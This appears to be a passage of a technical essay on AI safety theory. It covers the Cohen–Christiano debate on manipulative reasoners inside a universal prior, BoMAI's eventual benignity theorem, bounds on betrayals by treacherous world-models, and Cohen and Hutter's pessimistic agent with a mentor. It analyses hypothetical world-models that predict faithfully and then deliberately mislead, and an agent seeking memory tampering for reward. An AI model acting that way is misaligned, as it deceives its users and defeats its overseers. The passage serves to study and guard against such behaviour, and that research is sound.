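If memory use does not distinguish a program containing reasoners from a harmless one that predicts equally well, the outcome depends on which is shorter. In a 2021 response to Christiano, Cohen argues that the program with reasoners is not shorter, mainly because the reasoners can only guess how to control the output tape.

In the discussion, Cohen gave the example of a small machine with 80 rules for output, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even reasoners who had worked out all the rest of their physics would face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. One of the machine's internal states might be vital to how their world works, but that would not make it any more likely to control the output. The one clue Cohen allowed them was that, if they exist because someone is running programs to make predictions,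 their world's output has probably matched that person's data so far. They could not learn from this which events in their world produce the output.

Christiano pointed out that even if a civilization makes a serious attempt in only 1% of cases, this puts its program at a disadvantage of only about 7 bits. Cohen objected that sensible agents do not act on arbitrary guesses. Given a choice between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1, they take the 0.9 rather than flip a coin to decide what to believe about the gamble. Christiano replied that guessing at random is just one of the civilization's options, and that it would choose whichever gave it the most influence for the resources it used.

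Cohen later put rough numbers on the steps:

| What the program needs | Cohen's best guess |
|---|---|
| Reasoners emerge | 18 bits |
| The program has not yet started its output | 18 bits |
| The reasoners guess well about which output they can control | 40 bits |
| They decide to output data that matter to important decision-makers | 15 bits |
| They decide to betray whoever uses the predictions | 5 bits |
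| **Total with reasoners** | **96 bits** |
| **A program that favors such data directly, without reasoners** | **30 bits** |

The 66-bit gap would give the direct program about 10^20 times as much weight. Christiano noted that the last two steps with reasoners imply that only one civilization in a million would try. He found this figure surprisingly low but not totally indefensible.

The 30-bit figure for the direct program is the hardest to believe. Thirty bits can distinguish only about a billion programs, and this one would have to recognize important decisions in every kind of possible world. Cohen did not know how to write it, but presumed it would be fairly short because the concept is fairly simple. A concept that is simple for people can still take a very long program to define. Cohen was also unsure of the number, and gave a range of 18 to 100 bits.

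Cohen and Hutter (2025) develop the comparison further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*. They argue that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and they reject six arguments to the contrary. One of these is Christiano's, which they call the Cartesian Demon Argument, after the demon that Descartes imagined might be the source of all his experiences. They note that Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

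Cohen and Hutter compare three explanations that a predictor might find for a set of data about human actions:

- **Earth directly.** The explanation describes how Earth works and where on Earth the data come from.
- **A sample of important worlds.** It describes what makes a world important and exploitable, which of these worlds is Earth, and where on Earth the data come from.
- **Reasoners who broadcast a sample.** It describes intelligent beings who, for the time being, broadcast data from a randomly chosen important and exploitable world. It must then also specify Earth and the location of the data.

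The last two explanations differ only in how they begin. A program could sample from whatever distribution the beings use to choose which world to copy, without including the beings, and Cohen and Hutter claim that this is much simpler. The beings would have to be intelligent and also willing to spend resources on a scheme that may be futile and whose success they could never check.

All three explanations include the location of the data. Christiano's argument starts from the large number of bits needed to pick out one camera or dataset, which seems to leave room for a cleverer explanation. Cohen and Hutter call this a mistake because the beings must also guess the right location, which is unlikely for the same reason. Cohen and Hutter are right that the beings gain no advantage here over a program that samples important worlds directly.

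Their claim that direct sampling is simpler is less secure, because they do not derive it. A program that samples directly has to contain a definition of an important and exploitable world, while a program with reasoners can omit it because its inhabitants work it out themselves, just as Wei Dai's robot works out how to build a spacecraft. Which program is shorter depends on how many bits the definition takes, and nobody has written that definition.

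Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with reasoners were simpler, we should believe that something like a Cartesian demon has been feeding us a lifetime of observations. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the universal prior as a standard for their own beliefs. Someone who rejects the conclusion could decide that the universal prior is a bad guide to such questions, but that would not help an agent that has the prior built in.

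Suppose that a harmless program and a manipulative one use the same amount of memory and predict equally well everything that BoMAI and the mentor actually do. Evidence will never change their relative weight, so the shorter program will always outrank the longer one, even if they differ by only one bit. Because BoMAI plans with only one world-model at a time, it will never plan with the longer program, whether that is the harmless one or the manipulative one.

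## Guarantees in the limit and guarantees at finite times

The Eventual Benignity Theorem states that, with a severe enough memory penalty, there is probably an episode after which every world-model BoMAI plans with is benign. It doesn't limit how late that episode comes, so the theorem would still hold if BoMAI caused harm in a billion earlier episodes. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano made this point about alien reasoners inside a world-model, who could cause trouble any finite number of times. Wei Dai replied that people need a guarantee for every episode or a limit on the total damage. Cohen had neither, and acknowledged that the paper did not mention this gap.

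The delay comes from the accuracy part of the proof, because the Space Requirements Assumption covers only world-models that are accurate about the entire future. Suppose a world-model predicts perfectly for 10,000 episodes and in the next one predicts a reward that does not come. It already counts as badly inaccurate in the first episode, so the assumption does not cover it and it may use less memory than μ. Nothing in the proof then stops it from leading until the predicted reward fails to arrive. The memory part of the proof does not cause the delay, because a small enough b probably keeps world-models that use more memory than μ from ever taking the lead.

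### How many betrayals the prior leaves room for

Bayesian prediction does come with a guarantee at finite times, at least for the mixture ξ. It follows from Bayes' rule in four steps.

1. The mixture includes μ with weight w(μ), so it gives every history h a probability of at least w(μ) · μ(h).
2. Therefore ln[μ(h)/ξ(h)] is at most ln(1/w(μ)).
3. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per step.
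4. If we average over the histories that μ generates, the term for step t becomes the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence dₜ between the true prediction and the mixture's. This is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise.

The total expected error over any number of steps is therefore limited:

Σ dₜ ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

If w(μ) is 2^−1000, the mixture's errors add up to at most 1,000 bits over all time. Suppose that in each betrayal some world-models are certain of a false outcome and all the others are certain of the true one. The error from each betrayal, in bits, then depends on the share of the weight held by the world-models that are wrong.

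| Weight behind the false prediction | Cost of one betrayal | Betrayals that fit into 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.152 bits | about 6,600 |
| 2% | 0.029 bits | about 34,000 |

The last two rows use the shares with which Cohen thought a coalition of manipulators could take over a mixture.

A series of manipulators could cause as many errors as the bound allows. Suppose the first has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on down to 2^−1000 for the thousandth, and μ also has a weight of 2^−1000. Each manipulator predicts perfectly until its turn, then makes one deliberately false prediction, which eliminates it. At its turn it has half of the remaining weight, so there can be 1,000 false predictions before only μ is left.

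BoMAI plans with the most probable world-model instead of the mixture. This prevents manipulators from combining their weight, but it also means that this bound does not apply to BoMAI, which could do far worse. Suppose a million manipulators each have very slightly more weight than μ, and again each makes one false prediction, in order of weight. Each false prediction hardly changes the mixture's prediction, because nearly all the weight is on world-models that contradict it, and the mixture's errors add up to about 20 bits in total. But each manipulator is the most probable world-model when its turn comes, so BoMAI can be misled all million times. In general, up to 1/w(μ) world-models can start with at least as much weight as μ, which is about 10^301 if w(μ) is 2^−1000.

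The memory penalty makes both numbers larger because it reduces the weight of μ. At 1,007 bits per cell, a true world-model with a million cells has a weight of about 2^(−1 billion), so even the mixture's allowance is about a billion bits. The bound does not distinguish betrayals from ordinary mistakes by lighter world-models, which would account for most of this allowance because BoMAI starts out ignorant.

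It also counts only predictions that turn out to be false. A world-model like Shah's, which hides the better options, makes no false prediction that BoMAI tests, so BoMAI could give harmful answers forever without using any of the allowance.

### Whether the memory penalty adds anything in the limit

If the theorem allows any finite number of disasters, it may hold without the memory penalty. Christiano made this point when he argued that BoMAI would eventually stop trying to tamper with its memory even under an ordinary prior. Suppose the stored-reward model starts with 2^50 times the weight of μ and predicts that each attempt to have someone tamper with the memory has a 20% chance of success. Each failed attempt multiplies its weight relative to μ by 0.8, so μ overtakes it after 156 failures. BoMAI then stops trying and is safe in the theorem's sense.

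This argument requires that BoMAI and everyone else survive the attempts, and that the attempts fail. If one succeeded, the computer's memory would contain the altered rewards, as the stored-reward model predicted, and μ would lose weight rather than that model. Christiano did assume that nothing ever corrupts the memory, and Cohen's theorem assumes this too.

Cohen wanted a proof that did not rely on such trial and error, and the penalty helps to provide one for the stored-reward model. That model makes the same predictions as μ about everything BoMAI normally does, so waiting would never remove it, but the penalty can exclude it from the first episode onward. Christiano's remaining doubt was that the theorem avoids other troublesome world-models only by waiting for them to fail. Christiano is right about a world-model that predicts well for 10,000 episodes and then makes a false prediction,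 because the proof removes it only after that prediction.

### The lookup table

Christiano's lookup-table example illustrates how late "eventually" can be. Under the first version of the prior, a program with a table of predictions for the first N episodes could avoid nearly all of the time penalty, and it kept this advantage as long as specifying N took less than about a trillion bits.

Short programs can specify enormous numbers. Writing 10^(10^10) takes only a few characters, while only about 10^14 hours have passed since the Big Bang. Christiano estimated that the time penalty would start to matter when N exceeded BB(10^12). BB is the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number that any program of a given length can output before it halts, and it grows faster than any computable function.

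Until then, BoMAI would behave as if the prior had no time penalty, and Christiano thought manipulative reasoners would probably take over during this period. Yet the limit theorem holds for this prior just as it does for a better one. Cohen had thought about precomputed predictions before, but did not recall noticing how bad the problem was at finite times.

The May 2019 revision fixed this by penalizing machines with many internal states, but the conference paper replaced that prior and did not specify the program weight v(T). A designer who based v(T) on a machine's description length would allow the table again, because a table stored in the machine's internal states takes up no cells on the limited tape. The 2021 prior prevents this by dividing weight equally among all machines with the same number of states. Each machine with enough states for a large table gets a negligible share because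 there are so many of them.

### Attempts to make the early episodes safe

Cohen first suggested having the mentor control the first E episodes. In the 2019 analysis, BoMAI becomes benign once the world-models that need too much computation have permanently lost the lead and the leading world-model accurately predicts BoMAI's own episodes. A long mentor period can last until the first condition is met, but it delays the second, because BoMAI has to act to test predictions about its own policy. With the published prior, a small enough b probably satisfies the first condition from the start, so the mentor period helps the proof even less.

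Cohen argued that the remaining danger is milder because BoMAI would have to be confused to cause harm, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. Cohen could not think of a dangerous world-model that might plausibly lead during this period, but gave this little weight because noticing the stored-reward model had taken months. The comparison with a confused car is misleading for manipulative world-models, because the definition counts them as inaccurate for deliberately false predictions they will make later. A reasoner that can wait 10,000 episodes can also wait for the mentor to leave.

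Another suggestion, which Cohen called shaky, was to limit how many computation steps a world-model may use per episode. The most accurate world-model within the limit would replace μ in the proof, and BoMAI would reach its best performance much sooner. Once the limit exceeded the computing power of a human brain, BoMAI should be intelligent enough to be useful. But the proof that heavier world-models rarely rank first requires the observations to come from μ, and here they would come from a world that no permitted world-model matches. The best predictor within the limit might also be a manipulative reasoner, as Wei Dai and Christiano feared.

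Cohen's proposal to raise a minimum amount of computation in stages would at least be quick. If the minimum rose by 5% per episode, it would go from a million steps to 10^15 in 425 episodes. The gap in computation between dangerous world-models and their harmless counterparts, which has not been proved to exist, would then have to be more than 5%.

Cohen and colleagues also argue informally that BoMAI should learn early on that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens. The mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. If a world-model assigns a 10% chance to some reward after the door opens, 50 demonstrations cut its relative weight to about 0.5%. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans there, and by then it would already believe that such plans bring no reward.

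This is a reasonable argument about an agent that slowly works out its own plans. It is weaker against the stored-reward model, which also predicts zeros after every demonstration because nobody tampers with the memory afterwards. It hardly applies to a manipulative world-model, which can cause BoMAI to print a harmful answer even while BoMAI fully believes the door rule. The paper suggests that if an agent eventually becomes unambitious, everything is probably "conspiring to make the agent unambitious" throughout its life. Cohen agreed with Wei Dai that similar wording in the draft would be misleading if alien reasoners could control BoMAI in the meantime, but did not expect that they could.

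### Safe with probability 1, or with high probability

Cohen's 2019 post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that an agent that learns what people value can be safe in the limit, but cannot be safe for its whole life with probability 1. Even if the agent learns correctly from the evidence it receives, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a positive probability that they will write exactly this sequence. In the long run the problem goes away, because flipped bits are rare enough for a competent learner to allow for them.

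Cohen is willing to take that risk, and the argument rules out only a guarantee with probability exactly 1. If the disaster requires 1,000 particular bits to flip, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, its probability is 10^−9000. A commenter suggested instead bounding the probability that the agent is worse than the best policy by a given margin at a given time. The pessimistic agent has a guarantee that holds with high probability for its whole lifetime, but it covers only unprecedented events.

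### Why traps rule out general regret bounds

The usual finite-time guarantee in reinforcement learning is a bound on regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects than the best policy would have. Researchers want total regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which this is impossible.

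An agent can take action a or action b. In the first environment, a gives a reward of 1 every time, while taking b even once leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the second, a and b are swapped. If an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in takes b first with probability p, its expected regret over 1,000 steps is at least 1,000 · p in the first environment and 1,000 · (1 − p) in the second. One of these is always at least 500, and both grow in proportion to the number of steps.

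Most theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or that something regularly resets the agent. Others ignore earlier mistakes by starting the comparison from the agent's current position, as BoMAI's theorem on human-level intelligence does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) places asymptotic optimality and the pessimistic agent's reward guarantee in this second category.

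### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy proves a regret bound in environments with traps by letting the agent delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value and must have at least a small probability ε of taking the best action in any state. The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor.

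1. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If under any of them the advisor would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on what happens, including what the advisor does, and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

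The agent is safe as long as it has not discarded the true hypothesis, because it then takes only actions that the real advisor might take. A manipulative hypothesis could make it delegate or take a poor action, but could not lead it into a trap.

If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). Making H 10,000 times larger therefore cuts the average regret per step to a tenth and requires ten times as many delegations. Early mistakes count in full toward this regret, unlike in BoMAI's theorems.

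However, the assumptions are much stronger than Cohen's. The environment must have finitely many states, and the designers must set the agent's parameters for a particular H in advance. The worst-case bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring the other factors, H must be about 10^22 before the bound on average regret falls below 0.1. A universal prior has infinitely many hypotheses, so there is no bound. The advisor must also avoid traps in every state, including states it would never have reached alone. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy describes a later version that allows the advisor a small probability of causing lasting damage.

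### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a prior over world-models. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of the chances for the actions taken. The agent never observes these chances, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

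Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor at a rate that shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, this range is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin flip has decided which of two actions is right in each section. A wrong action has an average chance of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps with only 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

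The positive result needs two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The second is that the agent can generalize between similar situations, meaning that copying what the mentor would do in a situation at distance d from the current one raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L · d, for some constant L. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help if it has never seen the mentor take the action the algorithm proposes in a situation close to the current one. The algorithm makes few mistakes, and asking for help keeps each one small.

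With the improved rates in the 2025 paper, an agent whose situations differ in only one dimension would make about 100 mistakes in 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake would add at most L/10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of L/100, and the agent would ask about a million questions. As runs get longer, the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero. But the risk falls very slowly if situations differ in many dimensions. To halve it, the run must be 16 times longer in one dimension and about 4 million times longer in ten.

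Plaut and colleagues then extend the result to environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state, so if the agent falls into a trap, the loss counts for the rest of the run. The agent's average regret goes to zero, and it asks for help less and less often. They believe this is the first such result for these environments.

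These theorems do not cover agents that consider every computable policy for the mentor, as BoMAI can. This class is too rich for the learning algorithm, because for any pattern of actions on a finite set of situations, some program produces it. The similarity assumption would also be hard to satisfy for an agent that prints text. Two messages may differ by one word and have very different effects on an operator, so a useful measure of distance would have to place them far apart. Plaut and colleagues answer that the agent only has to recognize unfamiliar situations and does not need to know the whole measure, though they accept that recognizing them is far from trivial.

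*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. Any algorithm that acts in the first round regardless of the situation can have infinite expected regret. A cautious algorithm can make average regret shrink to zero if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help, and no algorithm can guarantee this.

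## The pessimistic agent and its guarantee about unprecedented events

BoMAI's safety theorem allows any finite number of early disasters, but the guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's 2020 design, the pessimistic agent, covers the agent's whole lifetime. The agent will probably never cause any given event that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it. The designers need only a rough upper limit on how complicated a definition of the event would be, not the definition itself.

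The pessimistic agent has no sealed room and no episodes. It counts rewards arbitrarily far ahead, but gives each step's reward γ times the weight of the previous step's, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A policy's value is its expected discounted total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Power in the outside world could raise that total, so the agent lacks BoMAI's reason to ignore such power, and its safety has to come from how it plans.

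### Planning for the worst case

At each step, the agent chooses its own action as follows.

1. It updates the posterior weights of all world-models and ranks them from largest to smallest.
2. It takes world-models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds β, the pessimism level, which the designers set between 0 and 1. These world-models are the worst-case set.
3. It calculates the value of each policy under every world-model in the set and keeps the lowest. This is the policy's worst-case value.
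4. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case value and takes that policy's next action.

Following the rule is like playing a game against an opponent who picks the world-model after seeing the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter adapted the rule from Sunehag and Hutter's (2015) optimistic agent, which plans for the best case in order to explore.

In the lever example, suppose that Rest, which falsely predicts a reward for leaving the lever alone, has a shorter program than Lever, which is true. After three rewarded presses, Rest has 54.3% of the weight, Lever 27.1% and Coin 18.6%. The table covers only the next reward.

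| β | Worst-case set | Worst case if the agent presses | Worst case if it does not | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rest | 0.9 | 1 | Leave the lever alone |
| 0.75 | Rest, Lever | 0.9 | 0.1 | Press |
| 0.95 | Rest, Lever, Coin | 0.5 | 0.1 | Press |

A false promise misleads the agent only if every world-model in the set predicts the promised outcome, but a false threat misleads it if even one predicts the threatened outcome. A larger β therefore protects the agent more against false promises but exposes it more to false threats. If the set included every world-model that the evidence had not ruled out, some would predict zero reward forever after any action, so the agent could never prefer one action to another. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

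Their appendix also contains a planning algorithm, but it is more pessimistic than the definition, which is what the theorems are about. The algorithm takes a separate minimum at each future step, while the definition takes one minimum for the whole policy. Suppose one world-model predicts rewards of 0 and then 1, and another predicts 1 and then 0. Without discounting, the worst total under the definition is 1, but the algorithm combines the two zeros and gets 0.

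### When the mentor acts instead

An agent that relied only on its own plans would never test a false threat. The mentor may test it by taking the action that the agent avoids. Before each step, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor.

1. It draws one world-model at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights.
2. It draws a mentor-model, a policy that the mentor might be following, in the same way. The weights of mentor-models change only when the mentor acts.
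3. It calculates X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
4. It compares X with Y, the highest worst-case value of any policy, and draws a random positive number Z.
5. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent acts.

Suppose that β is 0.95 in the lever example, so that Y is 0.5, and that Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent draws Lever and a mentor who always presses, X is 0.9. X then exceeds Y by 0.4, so the agent defers with probability 0.2. If it draws Lever and a mentor who never presses, X is 0.1, which is below Y, so the agent acts. If it considers these two mentors equally likely, it defers with an overall probability of about 0.15.

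BoMAI defers to its mentor for a whole episode when it expects to learn something, whereas the pessimistic agent defers for a single step when the mentor might earn more than the agent's own cautious plan guarantees. Since X is at most 1 and Z exceeds 1 half of the time in this example, the pessimistic agent acts in at least half of the steps in which Y is positive, so it keeps getting evidence about its own policy.

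Cohen and Hutter call the case Y = 0 the zero condition. It arises when, for every policy, some world-model in the set predicts no further reward. To make this rare, the designers must never give a reward below some small positive number. In the online post announcing the agent, Cohen noted that breaking this rule would undermine the performance results but not the safety results.

### Why the top world-models come to agree

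Cohen and Hutter prove two performance results that hold for any β between 0 and 1 if the true world-model μ and the mentor's true policy have positive prior weight.

- With probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually stays above the mentor's minus any margin, however small.
- With probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero.

As with BoMAI, the comparison starts from the agent's current position, and the agent may never completely stop deferring. Neither result includes a rate.

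Both results rest on a lemma called Merging of Top Opinions, which states that the largest error of any world-model in the worst-case set goes to zero. A world-model's error is the biggest difference between its probability and μ's for any future event under the agent's policy. Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009), which BoMAI's proof also uses, already showed that each world-model either merges with the truth or loses all its weight. That doesn't quite prove the lemma, because the worst-case set changes over time. An endless succession of bad world-models could each enter the set briefly, make an error and leave, so that the set always contained a bad one even though each eventually lost its weight.

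The proof rules this out in three steps.

1. With probability 1, the weights that the individual world-models end up with add up to 1. Suppose instead that 10% of the weight kept passing to new world-models forever. The agent could set aside any finite number of world-models, and the rest would still hold nearly 10% again and again. But it could set aside so many that the rest started with almost no weight. To recover 10%, they would have to predict enormously better than μ, and data that come from μ almost never allow that.
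2. A finite number of world-models therefore ends up with nearly all the weight. From some time onward, the worst-case set contains only members of this finite group.
3. Every member of the group keeps some weight, so each merges with the truth. Because the group is finite, its largest error also goes to zero.

The agent's worst-case estimate of its own policy's value therefore approaches the true value, but the agent can remain pessimistic about actions it has not tried.

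To see why the agent matches its mentor, suppose the mentor's policy were better than the agent's by 0.1 at infinitely many steps. The agent keeps drawing the true pair of world-model and mentor-model with some minimum probability, and Z is sometimes very small, so the agent regularly defers to the mentor at those steps. Its top world-models then become accurate about what follows one action by the mentor. If that action explained the mentor's advantage, the agent's own plan would include it, so the advantage must come later. The same argument applies to two mentor actions in a row, then three, and so on. But with γ at 0.99, all rewards more than 230 steps away together contribute less than 0.1 to the value, so they cannot account for the mentor's advantage.

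The agent defers less and less for the same reason. Once no plausible mentor in a plausible world does noticeably better than the worst-case value, X can exceed Y + Z only if Z is tiny.

### What counts as an event

An event E is a set of histories that each end with an action. It happens when the history so far, including the action just chosen, belongs to the set. "The agent presses the red button" is an event. Cohen's example in the announcement is "Everyone is probably about to be dead", which contains every history for which that is true after the last action.

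The proof requires a program that can recognize E while the agent is running, using only the history and the action, without waiting for the result. No such program can detect an event in a distant city that leaves no trace in the agent's observations.

The program must also be fast enough. Cohen and Hutter let the designers limit the time and memory that world-models may use, and the theorem covers events whose test fits within a corresponding limit. For example, if world-models may take on the order of t² computing steps to produce the first t observations, a test for E may take on the order of t steps at time t, because running it at every time up to t takes about t² steps in total. If world-models may take any polynomial amount of time, the test may too.

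Some events are determined by what the agent has just observed. If E is "the last observation reported a fire", every action after such a report makes E happen. The theorem implies that the mentor will probably choose the first action after the report.

### The theorem and its proof

The Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem states that, over the agent's whole lifetime,

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

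The constant c_E is the prior weight of a particular altered copy of μ, divided by w(μ). The proof is as follows.

1. Let μ_E be a world-model that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. A program for it runs μ and the test for E side by side, so it belongs to the agent's class. Its prior weight is c_E · w(μ).
2. Until E happens, μ_E and μ give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so μ_E keeps exactly the share c_E of μ's weight.
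3. The worst-case set covers more than β of the total weight, which leaves less than 1 − β outside it. If μ_E weighs more than 1 − β, it must be in the set.
4. While μ_E is in the set, any policy whose next action would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition applies and the mentor acts.
5. The agent can therefore cause E for the first time only if μ's weight has fallen to (1 − β)/c_E or below.
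6. By Doob's inequality, the probability that μ's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Setting w(μ)/k equal to (1 − β)/c_E gives the bound.

Doob's inequality, the result about gamblers from BoMAI's proof, applies here because the reciprocal of μ's weight stays the same on average. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the only rival, with equal weight, is that it always lands heads. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/2, whose reciprocal is 2. After one flip, its weight is 1/3 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The reciprocals are 3 and 1, which again average to 2.

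The proof does not require μ_E to be plausible. It only has to avoid refutation, and nothing can refute it before E happens.

Cohen and Hutter draw two corollaries. The first is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor has zero probability of taking, as long as a program in the permitted class can recognize such actions. This is a weak restriction if the mentor is a person, who might do almost anything with some tiny probability. The second is that causing an unprecedented event is probably never useful to the agent, since the agent's worst-case value afterwards would be zero.

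### How much pessimism the bound requires

For a failure probability of at most 1%, the bound requires

1 − β ≤ 0.01 · c_E · w(μ)

Suppose c_E is 2^−50. Under a universal prior, this means that the test for E and the switch to zero reward add 50 bits to the program for μ.

| Starting weight of μ | Largest permitted 1 − β |
|---|---|
| 2^−1000 | 8 × 10^−319 |
| 2^−100 | 7 × 10^−48 |
| 0.01 | 9 × 10^−20 |

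In the last row, β is a decimal point followed by nineteen nines and then 11. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic would round every β in the table to exactly 1.

Cohen and Hutter think the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could choose the first N actions, and the posterior after those actions would become the new prior. If training raised the weight of μ from 2^−1000 to 0.01, the required 1 − β would be about 10^299 times larger.

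Training probably cannot do this, because it does not remove world-models that are wrong only about actions the mentor never takes. If one of these agreed with μ about everything the mentor does and had a program 100 bits shorter, μ's weight would stay below 2^−100, as in the middle row, however long the training lasted. The designers also cannot check μ's weight, because they do not know which world-model is μ.

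Fifty bits is about six characters of text. The test can reuse anything that the program for μ already contains, but a test for "Everyone is probably about to be dead" would probably still need many more bits, and each extra bit halves the permitted 1 − β.

More seriously, the agent cannot distinguish a dangerous event from any other new event that is equally simple. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) shows that every time step is a new event, because a program can identify it by its number. Specifying the number t takes about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits, or about 40 bits for a billion. If the rest of the program adds no more than 10 bits, "this is step one billion" is an event of at most 50 bits, and so is every earlier step.

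For the 2020 agent, a single 99% guarantee covers all events with c_E of at least 2^−50 at once, because the failure in step 5 of the proof is a fall in the weight of μ. Every action at step one billion causes the event "this is step one billion", so the mentor must choose that action. The same holds for every earlier step, so with 99% probability the mentor chooses all of the first billion actions, which would take 32 years at one action per second. If the agent is to start acting before the millionth step, the guarantee can cover only events of fewer than about 39 bits. This is consistent with the theorem that deferral eventually fades.

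Cohen acknowledged in the announcement that it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. Rohin Shah commented that, more broadly, it is unclear whether any method that does not depend on human values can both rule out all catastrophes and remain useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Judging by the numbers above, there may be no value of β that makes this agent both safe and useful enough, if "safe" means what the theorem guarantees.

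### Harms that the theorem allows

Applied to an event E, the theorem covers only the first occurrence. It can be applied separately to later ones, because "E happens for the second time" is also an event and takes only a few more bits to describe. If E takes 30 bits, each of its first several thousand occurrences can be described in fewer than about 50. But the protection weakens with every repetition, and the first occurrence of a catastrophe may be the only one that matters.

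A harm can also build up from familiar steps. Suppose the mentor has often released a small amount of a chemical into a river, and the agent does the same every day. Passing a particular total is new even though no single release is, and the theorem covers this event if a simple program can calculate the total from the history. The theorem does not help if the harm depends on something the agent never observes, such as how much a factory upstream has released.

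A greater difficulty is that the theorem concerns the action at which E happens, and an earlier action may have made E inevitable. The agent has some reason to avoid such earlier actions, because μ_E predicts no reward after E. But when γ is 0.99, the first 500 steps account for 99.3% of the value of a steady stream of rewards, so μ_E lowers the worst-case value of a policy that leads to catastrophe after 500 steps by less than 1%. When the catastrophe shows up in an observation, the mentor takes over and formally causes the event.

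Cohen answers in the announcement that "the agent takes an action which eventually causes E" is also an event, and that it happens immediately. The theorem applies to this event only if the test for it is within the permitted limits, and Cohen notes that it may not be, even when the test for E is. Recognizing such an action requires forecasting its consequences, and with two possible observations per step, there are 2^500 possible sequences over 500 steps.

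The theorem also does not protect against a careless mentor. Cohen's 2023 Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, describes the result as covering novel events "that a mentor would never cause". Even a careful mentor may not meet this condition, because the mentor must act in situations that the agent has created. A driver who would never skid on an icy road may be unable to prevent a crash after taking over a car that is already skidding.

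### A mentor who flips a coin

Even an extremely pessimistic agent need not behave just like its mentor, as an example from Cohen and Hutter shows. The agent can choose heads for a reward of 1 or tails for a reward of 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, which gives a value of 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that for every level of pessimism β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half by some margin.

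The proof relies on the fact that the agent's value must eventually return to 3/4, or arbitrarily close to it, even just before the agent chooses tails. If the agent then alternated between tails and heads, its value would be 1/2 + γ/(2(1 + γ)), which is 0.737 if γ is 0.9 and below 3/4 for any permitted γ. Heads must therefore soon outnumber tails after each choice of tails.

An observer could notice the difference. Suppose the observer starts out undecided between a fair coin and one with a small bias toward heads. If the mentor makes every choice, the chance that the observer ever becomes 99% certain of the bias is at most about 1%. With the agent in charge and a small enough bias, the observer reaches that certainty with probability 1, so an event that is unlikely under the mentor can be certain under the agent.

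The event that the observer becomes certain is also simple and unprecedented, so the precedent theorem applies to it. Since both theorems hold, with enough pessimism the mentor almost always makes the decisive choice. The agent's earlier choices bring the evidence close to the threshold, and an ordinary flip by the mentor then pushes it past. The agent has respected precedent in the theorem's sense, yet it has raised the probability of the outcome from about 1% to 100%.

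### The case for the agent without a theorem

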